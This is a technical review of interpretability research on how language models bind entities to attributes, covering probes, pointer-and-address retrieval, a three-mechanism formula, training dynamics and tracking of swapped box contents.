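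The right pairing can also remain readable when a model makes an ordinary mistake. *Legible Failures* (2026) used texts that assign an obligation to each of several entities and trained probes to recover the obligation of the entity being asked about. A probe might succeed by picking up the most recent obligation, so the test kept the text fixed and asked about each entity in turn. In 15 of 16 models, all except Pythia-410M, the probe's output followed the entity in the question more often than chance. *Legible Failures* concludes that failed trials still contain a signal for the right pairing, but that this signal does not determine the model's output. The result is an average over many failures, so it doesn't show whether the right answer is recoverable in any particular case.

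### When order and pairing disagree

Feng and colleagues found that adding phrases between a name and its country or changing the sentence form in several ways did not reduce the probes' accuracy. But all of those forms mentioned the countries in the same order as the names. The order is reversed in "Alice and Bob are friends. The latter lives in Germany, the former in France." A score that recorded only order would always get such texts wrong, and one that paired each country with a name at random would get both pairs right a quarter of the time. The probes got both right in 44 per cent of texts.

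In 78 per cent of the failures, the probes assigned both countries to the same person, so they followed the order completely in at most about 12 per cent of all texts. When Feng and colleagues required each person to have a different country, accuracy rose to 76 per cent. The subspace therefore seems to contain signals for both the order and the actual pairing, and neither reliably overrides the other.

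The fault may lie partly in the model, which tended to answer that both people were called Alice when given "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France". However, in plots of the binding score for a few sentences, "the former" and "the latter" share the tag of the person they refer to, whichever phrase comes first. A simple count of mentions would not produce this pattern.

In longer texts, too, each entity or relation seems to have a number that it keeps after its first mention. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studied texts that give several facts about each person, such as a birthplace and a current home. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the activation at each attribute encodes one number for the entity and one for the relation, and two to five directions are enough to recover both. The attributes form a rough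 grid when plotted on the two strongest directions. Moving an attribute's activation across the grid changed whether the model retrieved that attribute, while disturbing random directions had little effect.

They then changed the order of the facts about the second and third people but left the first person's facts alone. If the first person's birthplace comes before their home, birthplace is relation 1, and it should remain so even where a later sentence mentions the home first. Directions fitted on either set of texts, original or reordered, predicted the numbers in the other with an R² of around 0.8 (1 would be a perfect fit). This suggests that the numbers reflect the order in which the text introduces the relations more than the order of words in each sentence. The numbers also carry some meaning, since relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", lie close together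 on the grid.

Order may be one of several such indices. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports that a low-dimensional index, distinct from the entity, its order and its attribute, encodes the discourse space in which a fact holds.

### Beyond the templates

On the gender-bias texts, Dai and colleagues (2026) identified the right owner in 95 per cent of stereotypical cases and 94 per cent of the others, which was better than the scores from second derivatives. But their method needs labelled texts, and directions fitted on one subject, such as cities, often predicted poorly on another. Shifting the activations by the average difference between the two subjects improved the fit. However, their formula defines this shift separately for each combination of entity and relation, so applying it to a new text seems to require knowing the numbers one is trying to read. On a standard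 collection of real documents, they could identify the signal when the passages resembled the training texts.

Another limit is that the propositional probes have not been tested on texts with more than two people. Feng and colleagues can exchange the second and third pairs in a text using their 50 directions, but the score built from those directions does not clearly separate the two pairs. They suspect that some directions are unrelated to binding and add noise, or that the set is incomplete. So directions that can change a binding may not be enough to read it clearly.

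Probes can also find structure that the model does not use. *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, a post on jackransome's personal blog, describes training probes for order at two points in a language model's retrieval mechanism. One set found a tidy, interpretable arrangement, but interventions showed that the model did not use it. The other set found no such arrangement, and what it did find was only partly responsible for the model's answers.

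Whether a probe can recover a fact also depends on which tokens it reads. Feng and colleagues read each fact from the tokens that state it, which works as long as the text never revises the fact. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested texts in which objects move between boxes and probed the final token in Llama-3.1-70B for the contents of all the boxes. The probes did not find them, so a monitor that reads only the last token would miss most of the current state.

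## How the model retrieves the bound partner

In "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", matching tags link "Ann" and "pie". To answer "Who loves pie?", the model must also look up "Ann" given only "pie", and produce it at the last token of the prompt, where it makes its prediction.

### Pointers and addresses

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a pattern they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of one piece of information. It stores the first, the address, at an earlier token beside the payload, which is content that may be useful later. It moves the second, the pointer, to a later token. An attention head then forms its query from the pointer and a key from the address. The query and key match because both copies come from the same source, so the head copies the payload to the later token.

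Applied to the question about pie, with order of mention as the shared information, the pattern would run like this:

1. While reading the statements, the model marks "Ann" as the second person and "pie" as the second food.
2. At "pie" in the question, attention finds the earlier "pie" and fetches the number 2.
3. The number moves to the last token, where it acts as a pointer to the second person.
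4. An attention head matches the pointer with the number stored at "Ann" and copies the name.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that storing addresses is useful because the statements come before the question, and an address lets the model leave content where it is until a later token requires it.

One account of retrieval, tested on short stories about beliefs, has two lookups. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question asks what Carla believes the cup contains. In this account, the vector at each drink holds the order numbers of its character and container as an address, and the drink's own order number as the payload. The model first uses the order numbers of Carla and the cup to fetch the payload, which is 2. It then uses that number as a pointer to the second drink and fetches the word "coffee".

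Prakash and colleagues tested what the last token holds in Llama-3-70B-Instruct with an interchange intervention, copying the token's vector from a run on a source story into a run on the original story. The source story mentions Carla and her cup first and fills the cup with tea. The first drink in the original story is beer, which is the right answer to neither story. The copied vector should make the model output "tea" if it already holds the answer, or "beer" if it holds a pointer to the first drink. Copying the vector at layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", while copying it after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 test cases. The last token therefore seems to hold only a pointer until the model retrieves the word between layers 52 and 56.

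Prakash and colleagues ran a second experiment to look for the addresses. The source story had the same two sentences in reverse order, so "beer" belonged to the second group instead of the first. They replaced the vector at each drink with the vector for the same drink in the source story. Since the words were identical, any effect had to come from something else stored with them. When they replaced the vectors between layers 33 and 38, the model's answer changed from "coffee" to "beer".

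Changing the numbers at the characters and containers had no such effect, because the address and the pointer both derive from those numbers and still matched. When Prakash and colleagues held the vectors at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer could change, the answer flipped (layers 20 to 34).

The same logic explains a gap in their results for stories with a sentence saying whether one character can see the other. Copying that sentence's vectors from a story with the opposite condition changed the answer at layers 10 to 23. Copying the vectors of the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. Between those ranges, copying either set alone didn't change the answer, but copying both did. Prakash and colleagues infer that the sentence holds an address and the later tokens hold its pointer.

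The interventions gave the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the Qwen model also showed it with three groups. On an existing set of more varied stories, Llama-3-70B-Instruct again seemed to use pointers and addresses, but in different subspaces from those in the simple stories. A subspace found in one kind of text may therefore not reveal the pointer in another. The experiments also covered only stories with at most three groups and questions that the models answered correctly, and the answer was always the last item in its group.

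Even the final copying step involves tokens other than the last one and the answer. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* that Qwen3-8B extracts a name from the prompt mainly in two groups of layers in the second half of the model. When they stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, the model often gave a different form of it, such as "George" for "Orwell", even though the last token could still attend to the name.

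### Three kinds of pointer

A pointer could contain something other than an order number. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms by what the last token holds just before the model retrieves the answer. The table applies each mechanism to the question "What does Ann love?" about the same two statements.

| Mechanism | Content of the pointer | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The number of the group, here 2 | The food in the second group |
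| Lexical | The word in the question, here "Ann" | The food bound to Ann |
| Reflexive | A direct pointer to the answer, here "pie" | The word "pie", if the text contains it |

The lexical mechanism needs the vector at the answer to hold an address that identifies the answer's partner. If the statement is "Ann loves pie", this works for "What does Ann love?" because "pie" comes after "Ann", so attention can bring Ann's identity to "pie". It fails for "Who loves pie?" because the answer is "Ann", and a token can't attend to later tokens, so no information about pie can reach the vector at "Ann".

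The reflexive mechanism gets around this. "Ann" creates a pointer to itself, and attention copies this pointer forward to "pie". When "pie" appears again in the question, attention finds the earlier "pie" and fetches the pointer, which then moves to the last token and leads back to "Ann". A model could still answer by group number without such a pointer, because "Ann" carries its own number whatever follows. But to find the name through the word "pie", the model needs the stored pointer.

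Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked these routes in gemma-2-2b-it by blocking attention between chosen tokens in texts that listed objects in boxes. For "What is in Box Q?", where the answer comes first in its group, they stopped the box's letter in the question from attending to its earlier mention and the token after that mention. Accuracy fell to 6 per cent when they did this in layers 8 to 12. For "Which box is the medicine in?", where the answer comes last, they stopped "medicine" in the question from attending to any of the listed items, at every layer. Accuracy was still 90 per cent. The word in the question can therefore supply a lexical pointer by itself, but a reflexive pointer has to come from the earlier text.

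In both directions, information reaches the last token mainly through the question's key word. Blocking the last token's attention to the key word in layers 11 to 16 lowered accuracy from 98 to 37 per cent. By those layers, some of the information had moved to the token after the key word, and blocking attention to both tokens lowered accuracy to 8 per cent.

### One swap with three predictions

In ordinary text the three pointers lead to the same answer, so correct answers cannot reveal which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with pairs of texts like these:

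```
Original:  Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea.
           What does Tim love?

Source:    Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea.
           What does Ann love?
```

The answer is "tea" in the original prompt and "pie" in the source prompt. The experiment copied the vector at the source prompt's last token into the original run, at a layer where the model had assembled its pointers but had not yet retrieved the answer. Ann is in the second group in the source prompt, so the copied vector should contain the number 2, the word "Ann" and a direct pointer to "pie".

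In the original text, each of these selects a different answer. The number 2 selects "jam", because Joe loves jam in the second group. The word "Ann" selects "ale", and the direct pointer selects "pie". If the copied vector had no effect, the answer would stay "tea". Each of the four possible answers therefore has a different explanation.

But "pie" is ambiguous because it is also the answer to the source question. The model would output it if the last token already held the answer itself instead of a pointer. To distinguish the two possibilities, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source so that its answer was a word absent from the original. If Ann loves cod in the source, a vector holding the answer should make the model output "cod", while a pointer to "cod" should fail because the word isn't in the original text.

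At the last layer before retrieval, the intervention did not make the model output the absent word. The model instead used the group number and output an item in or near that group. One layer later, the same intervention did make it output the absent word. The model can therefore output words missing from the text, so the earlier vector must have held something that worked only if its target was in the text. Preventing the last token from attending to the target had the same effect as removing the word. The reflexive pointer stopped working at the earlier layer, but the model still output an answer it had already retrieved.

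### Lists of twenty groups

Gur-Arieh and colleagues applied the swap to nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They tested all nine on two tasks, one about boxes and one about musicians, styles and instruments, and tested gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten tasks. The lists had up to 20 groups, usually with three items in each.

The pattern was similar throughout. The model nearly always chose the item in the group the copied number referred to when that group was first or last. For groups in the middle, other signals mostly determined its choice, so the positional signal accounted for only about 20 per cent of choices in gemma-2-2b-it.

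That figure counts only exact matches. Many of the remaining outputs matched none of the three predictions, and these clustered around the group with the copied number. If the number was 10, for instance, the model might choose the item in group 9 or 11. In the middle of a list, the number still influences the answer, but only narrows it to nearby groups.

Position became a weaker cue for the middle groups as Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened the list from 3 groups to 20. Overlap between the vectors for those groups may explain this. Linear probes could easily identify the first and last groups from the activations, but the middle vectors overlapped, and more so as the number of groups grew. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, likewise finds that the directions for later places in a list lie closer together.

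The reflexive mechanism does the most to fill the gap when the answer comes first in its group, and the lexical mechanism does the most when it comes last. Both contribute when the answer is in the middle of a group of three. This pattern is expected with left-to-right attention, since an item can store information only about words that precede it.

The 20 per cent comes from runs in which the experimenters made the three signals conflict, so it does not measure how often a model answers correctly. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal point to the same item as the lexical or the reflexive one, gemma-2-2b-it consistently chose that item. A weak positional signal may do little harm when another signal points to the right item.

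The form of the prompt may matter too. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports a similarly diffuse positional effect in Gemma models when a text removes an object from a box. The effect largely disappeared when the prompt began with two worked examples.

### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each group i a score:

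```
score(i) =  w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²)
          + w_lex[i_L]   if i = i_L
          + w_ref[i_R]   if i = i_R

σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ
```

Here n is the number of groups, and i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers select. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so the positional term also gives some support to nearby groups. The curve's width σ depends on where i_P falls in the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each support a single group, with a weight that depends on that group's place in the list. The weights, along with α, β and γ, come from fitting the formula to data. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

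As the positional signal spreads out, the balance shifts toward the lexical group, even if the weights stay the same. In an invented example, w_pos is 10 and the lexical weight is 3. With σ = 0.5, as might hold near the start of a list, the bell curve peaks at about 0.8, so the positional group scores 8 and beats a lexical group elsewhere in the list, which scores 3. With σ = 2, the peak drops to about 0.2. The positional group then scores 2.0 and each of its neighbours 1.8, so the lexical group wins.

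To fit the formula, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran gemma-2-2b-it on the music task with 20 groups. For each of the 20³ = 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, they ran 150 interventions, converted the model's scores for the 20 candidate items into probabilities, and averaged the probabilities. They used 70 per cent of the resulting distributions for fitting and divided the rest between validation and testing.

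The table gives the Jensen–Shannon similarity between the predicted and the averaged distributions. This similarity is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap.

| Version of the formula | Answer is first item | Answer is second item | Answer is third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
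| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, one exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95. Exact position averages 0.44, below the 0.50 for a uniform guess, because it puts all its probability on one group and scores zero when the model selects a neighbouring one.

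Exact position is a strict version of the older view, though. A bell curve over position averages about 0.76 without the other two mechanisms. In Qwen2.5-7B on the same task, it averages about 0.83, against 0.93 for the full formula. Much of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.95 therefore comes from modelling position as a bell curve instead of an exact value. The lexical and reflexive terms account for the rest, and each matters most for the questions where left-to-right attention would favour it.

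The "95% agreement" that Gur-Arieh and colleagues report is the similarity between averaged distributions, not the share of individual answers that the formula predicts. Averaging can hide what happens in a single run. Suppose the positional pointer refers to group 10, and the model sharply selects group 9 in half the runs and group 11 in the other half. The average would be spread over both groups, just as it would be if every run split its probability between them. Fitting a bell curve to the average therefore doesn't show whether the pointer is blurred or is sharp but often misses.

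The fit provides causal evidence because its data come from interventions on the model. It shows that the three group indices are enough to predict, on average, how the last token's vector affects the model's choice among the listed items, including for combinations held out of the fitting. It does not identify three separate circuits, because each intervention replaced the entire vector and therefore all three pointers at once. The formula would fit equally well whether the pointers occupied separate directions or shared some.

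The formula also omits an interaction that Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed. The model's score for the lexical item falls when that item is close to the reflexive one, but w_lex depends only on the lexical item's position in the list. The formula can therefore reach a similarity of 0.95 and still get part of the mechanism wrong. The results with absent words and blocked attention are stronger evidence for distinct pointers than the quality of the fit.

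### Filler text and the number of groups

A list of 20 groups is longer than a list of 3, so the weakness in the middle could have been caused by length. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with sentences that contained nothing to bind, such as "this is a known fact", until they were as long as the list of 20. The balance between the mechanisms shifted slightly but stayed close to that of the unpadded list with the same number of groups. Over this range, the number of groups explains the change much better than the number of tokens does.

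Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested gemma-2-2b-it on longer versions of the boxes task, with up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups. The mixture of mechanisms stayed stable across a tenfold increase in length. With still more filler, the lexical mechanism lost influence, while the positional signal gained some but became more diffuse. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal carried almost no information about groups in the first half of the list, except the very first.

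Length therefore has its own effect, but only at scales far beyond those in the padding test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a weaker lexical signal combined with a noisier positional one might explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models tend to miss information in the middle of long inputs. They did not test this on ordinary documents. When they varied the wording of each statement, using 12 phrasings per task, they found the same pattern as with a fixed template.

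### Differences between architectures

All nine models in that study use rotary position embeddings in every layer. Many newer models change the embeddings' settings from layer to layer or omit the embeddings from the layers that attend to the whole text.

In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same swap on 22 models and 29 tasks. The positional mechanism had the largest share of the three in all 13 models that apply rotary embeddings uniformly. In the nine hybrid models, either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism led. Among outputs that matched one of the three predictions, the positional share ranged from 65 per cent in Qwen2.5-72B to 22 per cent in the smallest Gemma 4 model. Only a small gap separates the two classes, as their reported ratios imply a positional share of about 37 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 35 per cent for Command R7B, a hybrid.

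These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models with the same size and training settings. The first used rotary embeddings and full attention in every layer. The second restricted attention in half its layers to a window of 128 tokens. The third had the same windows but no position embeddings in its full-attention layers. On the boxes task, the positional mechanism accounted for 18 per cent of outputs in the first model, 19 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third, so the windows alone did not cause the drop.

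Probes on the same models suggest that the order numbers are the less reliable part. They recovered an item's place in the list with 95 per cent accuracy in the first model and 83 per cent in the third, but its partner with about 99 per cent accuracy in both. Enouen and Galhotra propose that a model has trouble numbering a long list consistently when the only layers with explicit position information attend to a short stretch of it. But even the first small model relied mainly on the lexical mechanism. They attribute that to the boxes task, so architecture isn't the whole explanation.

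The change in mechanism makes the models worse at telling similar keys apart but better at returning every value stored under a key. Enouen and Galhotra gave the small models texts with four keys, each made of four words, and asked for the value attached to one key. When the keys had two words in common, the first model answered correctly 85 per cent of the time and the third 57 per cent. When the task was to return every value stored under one key, with no competing key to reject, the first model scored 35 per cent and the third 81 per cent.

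## How binding is learned in training and updated when facts change

A transformer starts training with random weights, so it has to learn any tags or pointers from its data. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from small models trained from scratch on one artificial task.

### Following chains of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on short programs. Each program has 16 lines that set a variable to a digit or to another variable, and a final line that asks for one variable's value. A shortened program might look like this:

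```
k = 3
m = k
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, because z takes its value from q, q from b, and b from the third line. The real programs need between one and four such steps. They also contain irrelevant chains, like the one through k and m, so the model must determine which digit belongs to the queried variable.

Accuracy rose in two jumps. In the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12 per cent of the time. Accuracy then rose to 56 per cent as the model learned a shortcut of outputting the digit on the first line or, less often, the second. The shortcut works because the program generator is biased towards long chains, which tend to start early. The second jump began around step 14,000 and took accuracy to 99 per cent. The final model answered more than 99.9 per cent of unseen programs correctly.

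To trace the final mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of a chain and copied activations from the changed program into the original run. When the shortcut would fail, as in the program above, the digit travels along the chain. In that program, it would move from the "8" to the "b" in "q = b", then to the "q" in "z = q", and finally to the last line. A few attention heads in layers 6 to 9 move it from link to link, and one of them handles two links. But in four-step programs the trace disappears after the second link, so the account is incomplete for the longest chains.

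The last token of an assignment encodes both the variable's name and its value. At the "8" in "b = 8", one small set of directions encodes the digit and another encodes the name. Swapping only the digit directions with those from another program had the predicted effect in 92 per cent of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87 per cent. The model can therefore use the name to find the digit stored with it. Each assignment still has its own token position, so the model doesn't need to store several pairs in one vector.

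The final model still uses the shortcut it learned early in training. When the answer is on the first line, it sends the digit almost directly to the end of the program. It follows the chain only when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. The model therefore reaches near-perfect accuracy on this task with two methods, only one of which is general.

### The influence of training data

Small models seem more likely to learn general methods when their training data are varied. When Li and Webb restricted every token in their two-pair task to one role during training, either entity or attribute, the share of answers that switched after they exchanged the tags fell from 100 to 44 per cent. In a companion task, models had to complete patterns of the form ABA or ABB with new tokens. When models with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens reached 95 per cent accuracy, exchanging their representations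 of A and B still had little effect on their answers. The effect rose sharply with much longer training, so here too the models learned a general mechanism after a cruder solution.

Li and Webb also found a switching rate of 100 per cent in a plain network without attention. They conclude that these mechanisms emerge from data diversity, not from the transformer's architecture. But the plain network processes the whole input as one long vector, and the intervention changes that whole vector, so the result doesn't show where the network stores a tag or how it looks one up. Li and Webb leave the implementation open.

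Training data may also not determine how a model handles a changed fact. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained transformers with 26 million parameters on texts that state one value for a fact several times and later state a new value once. The right answer is the latest value, which is also always the rarest, so choosing the latest value and choosing the rarest both fit every training text. All 75 models they analysed were at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

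To tell the rules apart, Liao and Liang edited the texts so that the old value appeared once and the new one several times, with the new one still last. A model that prefers rare values should now lean towards the old value. In one setting, the edit had this effect on 10, 48 and 98 per cent of texts in three training runs that differed only in their random seed. The models first learned to copy a value from a fixed distance before the end. They abandoned this shortcut sooner when the old value appeared more often, and this difference in timing did replicate.

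### What fine-tuning changes

Large pretrained models already track entities to some extent, and further training on another subject can make them better at it. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested models on descriptions of seven boxes, each holding one object, and asked what one of the boxes contained. Llama-7B answered 66 per cent of the questions correctly. Two versions of it further trained on arithmetic scored 82 per cent.

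They used path patching to find the attention heads responsible. This method replaces what one head passes to another with its output from a scrambled prompt. They kept the connections that mattered most and then removed redundant heads, which left 72 heads in four groups. One group gathers information at the earlier mention of the queried box. A second, at the box's letter in the question, picks up information about the position of the right object, and a third moves that information to the last token. The fourth uses it to attend to the object and copy the word. This is an early description of what later work calls a lookback.

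Prakash and colleagues then tested these 72 heads in three fine-tuned models, replacing the output of every other head with its average.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through a small set of added weights | 0.82 | 0.73 |
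| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, changing the model's own weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random sets of the same size scored almost zero. In the arithmetic models, the original heads alone do better than the full Llama-7B model, so fine-tuning made them more effective. But they account for less than half of the gain from 0.66 to 0.82. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models directly, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly include the original 72. The extra heads perform the same functions as the original ones, so fine-tuning strengthened and enlarged the mechanism.

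They also copied head outputs from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B while both processed the same text. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy, and copying those of the heads that transmit its position also helped. The models' activations must therefore be similar enough for Llama-7B to use those of the fine-tuned models. All of these results come from a single task, in which no object moves.

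### Two accounts of a swap

Suppose Box R holds a ring, Box S a spoon and Box T a ticket, and the text then swaps the contents of R and S. To say what is in Box R, a model could form a new record at the swap that pairs R with the spoon. It could also keep the original pairs and work out the change when the question arrives. In that case, Box R has number 1 and the spoon has number 2. The model uses the swap to replace 1 with 2, then fetches the object with number 2.

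The model cannot overwrite the original pairs in either case, because later text cannot change the vectors at earlier tokens. To update the state, it would have to write a second record at or after the swap, while the outdated one stays available.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested the two accounts on texts like this in two Gemma and two Llama models. In interchange interventions on Gemma-2 9B, the object influenced the answer directly from its original mention. Information about the two boxes mattered mainly after the swap and passed through several tokens before reaching the end. If the model had stored the spoon with Box R at the swap, its influence should have passed through that new record.

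They also compared the full stop after the swap with the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Copying in the vector at the full stop from another text affected the answer about only one box, while doing the same at the colon had a stronger effect on the answers about all three. The effect at the colon is weak evidence because the model has to assemble its answer there on either account. The limited effect at the full stop is more informative, but a complete record could still be spread over other tokens in the swap sentence.

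### The circuit for rebinding

Using path patching, Oh and Demberg found a small set of heads that seems to carry out the change in steps:

1. At the swap, some heads pass on the place of the partner box, here S.
2. This steers other heads to the partner's number, so that 2 takes the place of 1.
3. At the colon, a further group reads the number 2. Oh and Demberg call these heads dereferencers.
4. The last group uses the number to attend to "spoon" in its original sentence and raises the score of that word.

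The model thus retrieves the other pair's number at the end, and only then the object. In Gemma-2 9B, a circuit of 38 of the 672 heads reached an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the whole model and 0.34 for random sets of heads. The circuits in the other models reached 0.91 in Gemma-3 12B (1.00 for the whole model), 0.84 in Llama-3.1 8B (0.99), and 0.71 in Llama-3.2 3B (0.71).

To test whether the dereferencers carry an address, Oh and Demberg copied their attention pattern from a text that listed the boxes in a different order, so that the answer belonged to the first pair. If they do, imposing this pattern on the original text should favour the ring, its first object. In Gemma-2 9B, the equivalent object's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) rose by 6.79. In a control where the texts differed only in their objects, the logit of the other text's object rose by only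 0.26.

They then shifted the pair number in these heads by adding the average vector difference between two pair numbers to the queries, the keys or both. If the heads match numbers, shifting only the queries or only the keys should redirect attention to the other pair, and shifting both should cancel out. The table gives the changes in the log ratio of attention to the other pair over the original pair, and in the other object's score relative to the original answer's.

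| Change | Gemma-2 9B, attention | Gemma-2 9B, answer | Llama-3.1 8B, attention | Llama-3.1 8B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| Query | 2.66 | 4.25 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Keys of boxes and objects | 2.08 | 3.51 | 1.20 | 2.92 |
| Query and keys | −0.12 | 1.57 | 0.98 | 1.05 |

In Gemma-2 9B, shifting the query multiplies the attention ratio by about 14, and shifting both sides returns it to its original value. The answer doesn't return completely, so the number probably has some influence outside this match. In Llama-3.1 8B, the query shift has no more effect than a random one. Gemma-3 12B shows the same pattern as Gemma-2 9B, but the query shift multiplies the ratio by only about 1.3. The evidence for matching on both sides therefore comes mostly from one model, while the evidence that the answer depends on the original pairs is broader.

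### What the swap sentence contains

A model may also store information at the swap that it doesn't later use. In *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, Wu and Shomali (2026) separated what a model stores from what it uses by manipulating the keys and values at an operation's tokens, which are all that later tokens can read from the operation. In one test, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a program that swaps two variables, and replaced the keys and values at the swap with those from a program whose variables had different values.

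A model that relies on a new record made at the swap should return a value from the other program. The unmodified model did so in 1.3 per cent of cases, and in 82 per cent it applied the swap to the values in the program it was given. This is the most direct test here of the two accounts, and it clearly favours the one in which the model works out the change at the end.

Yet the tokens of the swap sentence did carry information about what the boxes held. Wu and Shomali blocked attention from the question and answer tokens to every sentence except the swap, which names two boxes but no objects. Three unmodified models then answered at most 6 per cent of the questions correctly. Wu and Shomali next trained a small set of added weights that operate only at the question and answer tokens, so the stored keys and values did not change. With these weights, the models answered 75 to 100 per cent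 of the questions correctly.

This doesn't establish that the swap sentence holds the updated pairs. In a related test with assignments such as "a = b + 1", the trained weights used the value of b stored at the token "b". The swap sentence might likewise store what each box held before the swap, and the added weights might learn to exchange the two. Wu and Shomali say that their method cannot distinguish a lookup from a new computation.

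### Objects that the text adds or removes

Deferring the work seems to be common for other changes too. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, probes at the last token did not find the contents of all the boxes, but other probes there recovered the contents of the queried box. In CodeLlama-13B, these other probes were nearly 90 per cent accurate, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Earlier states of the queried box did not appear in earlier layers, so the model doesn't seem to apply the changes one by one as it computes the answer.

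For removals, the deferred information only marks the object as removed, without tying the mark to a box. This works as long as each object occurs only once. When a hat was in Box 3 and the text said to remove the hat from Box 0, which had none, CodeLlama-13B wrongly omitted the hat from Box 3's contents in 84 per cent of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49 per cent. Erasing the mark at the word for the object corrected 66 per cent of CodeLlama's failures and 59 per cent of Llama's.

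Models trained on one task can learn to combine changes as they go. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models, mostly with 160 million parameters, on sequences of rearrangements of three or five objects. The models learned to merge neighbouring rearrangements, so each layer doubled the number that a token could summarise. Some also worked out early on whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. But this training required the correct arrangement after every step, whereas a text about boxes usually has one question at the end. The boxes study offers another reason for the difference. Its texts name the objects that move, so a model can go back to them.

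### Tasks that would separate the accounts

Many tests of updating cannot show whether a model records the new binding when a fact changes or works it out later. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) separates tasks that state each fact once, tasks that overwrite a variable with a stated value, and harder tasks in which variables interact. If a text says that Box R now holds the spoon, that latest sentence contains the new pair, and the model only has to use it instead of the old one.

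Errors on such texts can at most suggest how a model handles updates. *When Context Changes* (2026) reassigned a variable repeatedly and found that 331 of 333 wrong answers were earlier values of that same variable. This fits a model that retrieves from the original statements and sometimes retrieves the wrong one, but a model that keeps a current record and sometimes fails to update it could make the same mistake.

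A chain of swaps would be more revealing. Suppose the ring starts in Box R and the spoon in Box S, and the text swaps the contents of R and S, then those of S and T. Box T now holds the ring. A model that updates its record after each swap can read this off. A model that works backwards from the question has to undo the latest swap first, going from T to S and then from S to R. If it applied the swaps in the order of the text, it would skip the first, go from T to S at the second, and answer "spoon". That mistake would suggest a late calculation. Oh and Demberg added a distracting second swap to their information-flow tests and found the same pattern, but they leave circuits for multiple swaps to future work.

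## Several bindings at one token position

A model can look up Bob's country by leaving each entity-attribute pair at its own tokens and using attention to find the right one. But attention also copies information forward, so the vector at one token can hold a whole pair, or information about two pairs. That vector alone then has to preserve which attribute belongs to which entity.

### A label and its option at the same token

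Feng and Steinhardt found one task that their binding vectors do not explain. The prompt gives two options, each a letter followed by "Negative" or "Positive", and then a film review. The model has to classify the review by answering with the correct letter. Because the options come first, the model has to represent which letter goes with which word without any information about which option it will need. LLaMA-30b could not handle this unusual format, so they used tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

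They ran the model on two prompts that differ only in the order of the letters:

```
Target            Source
C: Negative       A: Negative
A: Positive       C: Positive
```

They then copied activations from the source run into the target run, starting at the end of each line and working backwards. Copying the activations at the last two tokens of each line was enough to reverse almost all the answers. In the line for "Negative", these tokens were "ative", the last piece of the word, and the whitespace after it.

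Both tokens are identical in the two prompts, and "Negative" is the first option in both. A vector that held only the word and a tag for the first pair would be the same in both prompts, so copying it would change nothing. The copied vectors must contain something about the letter. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding.

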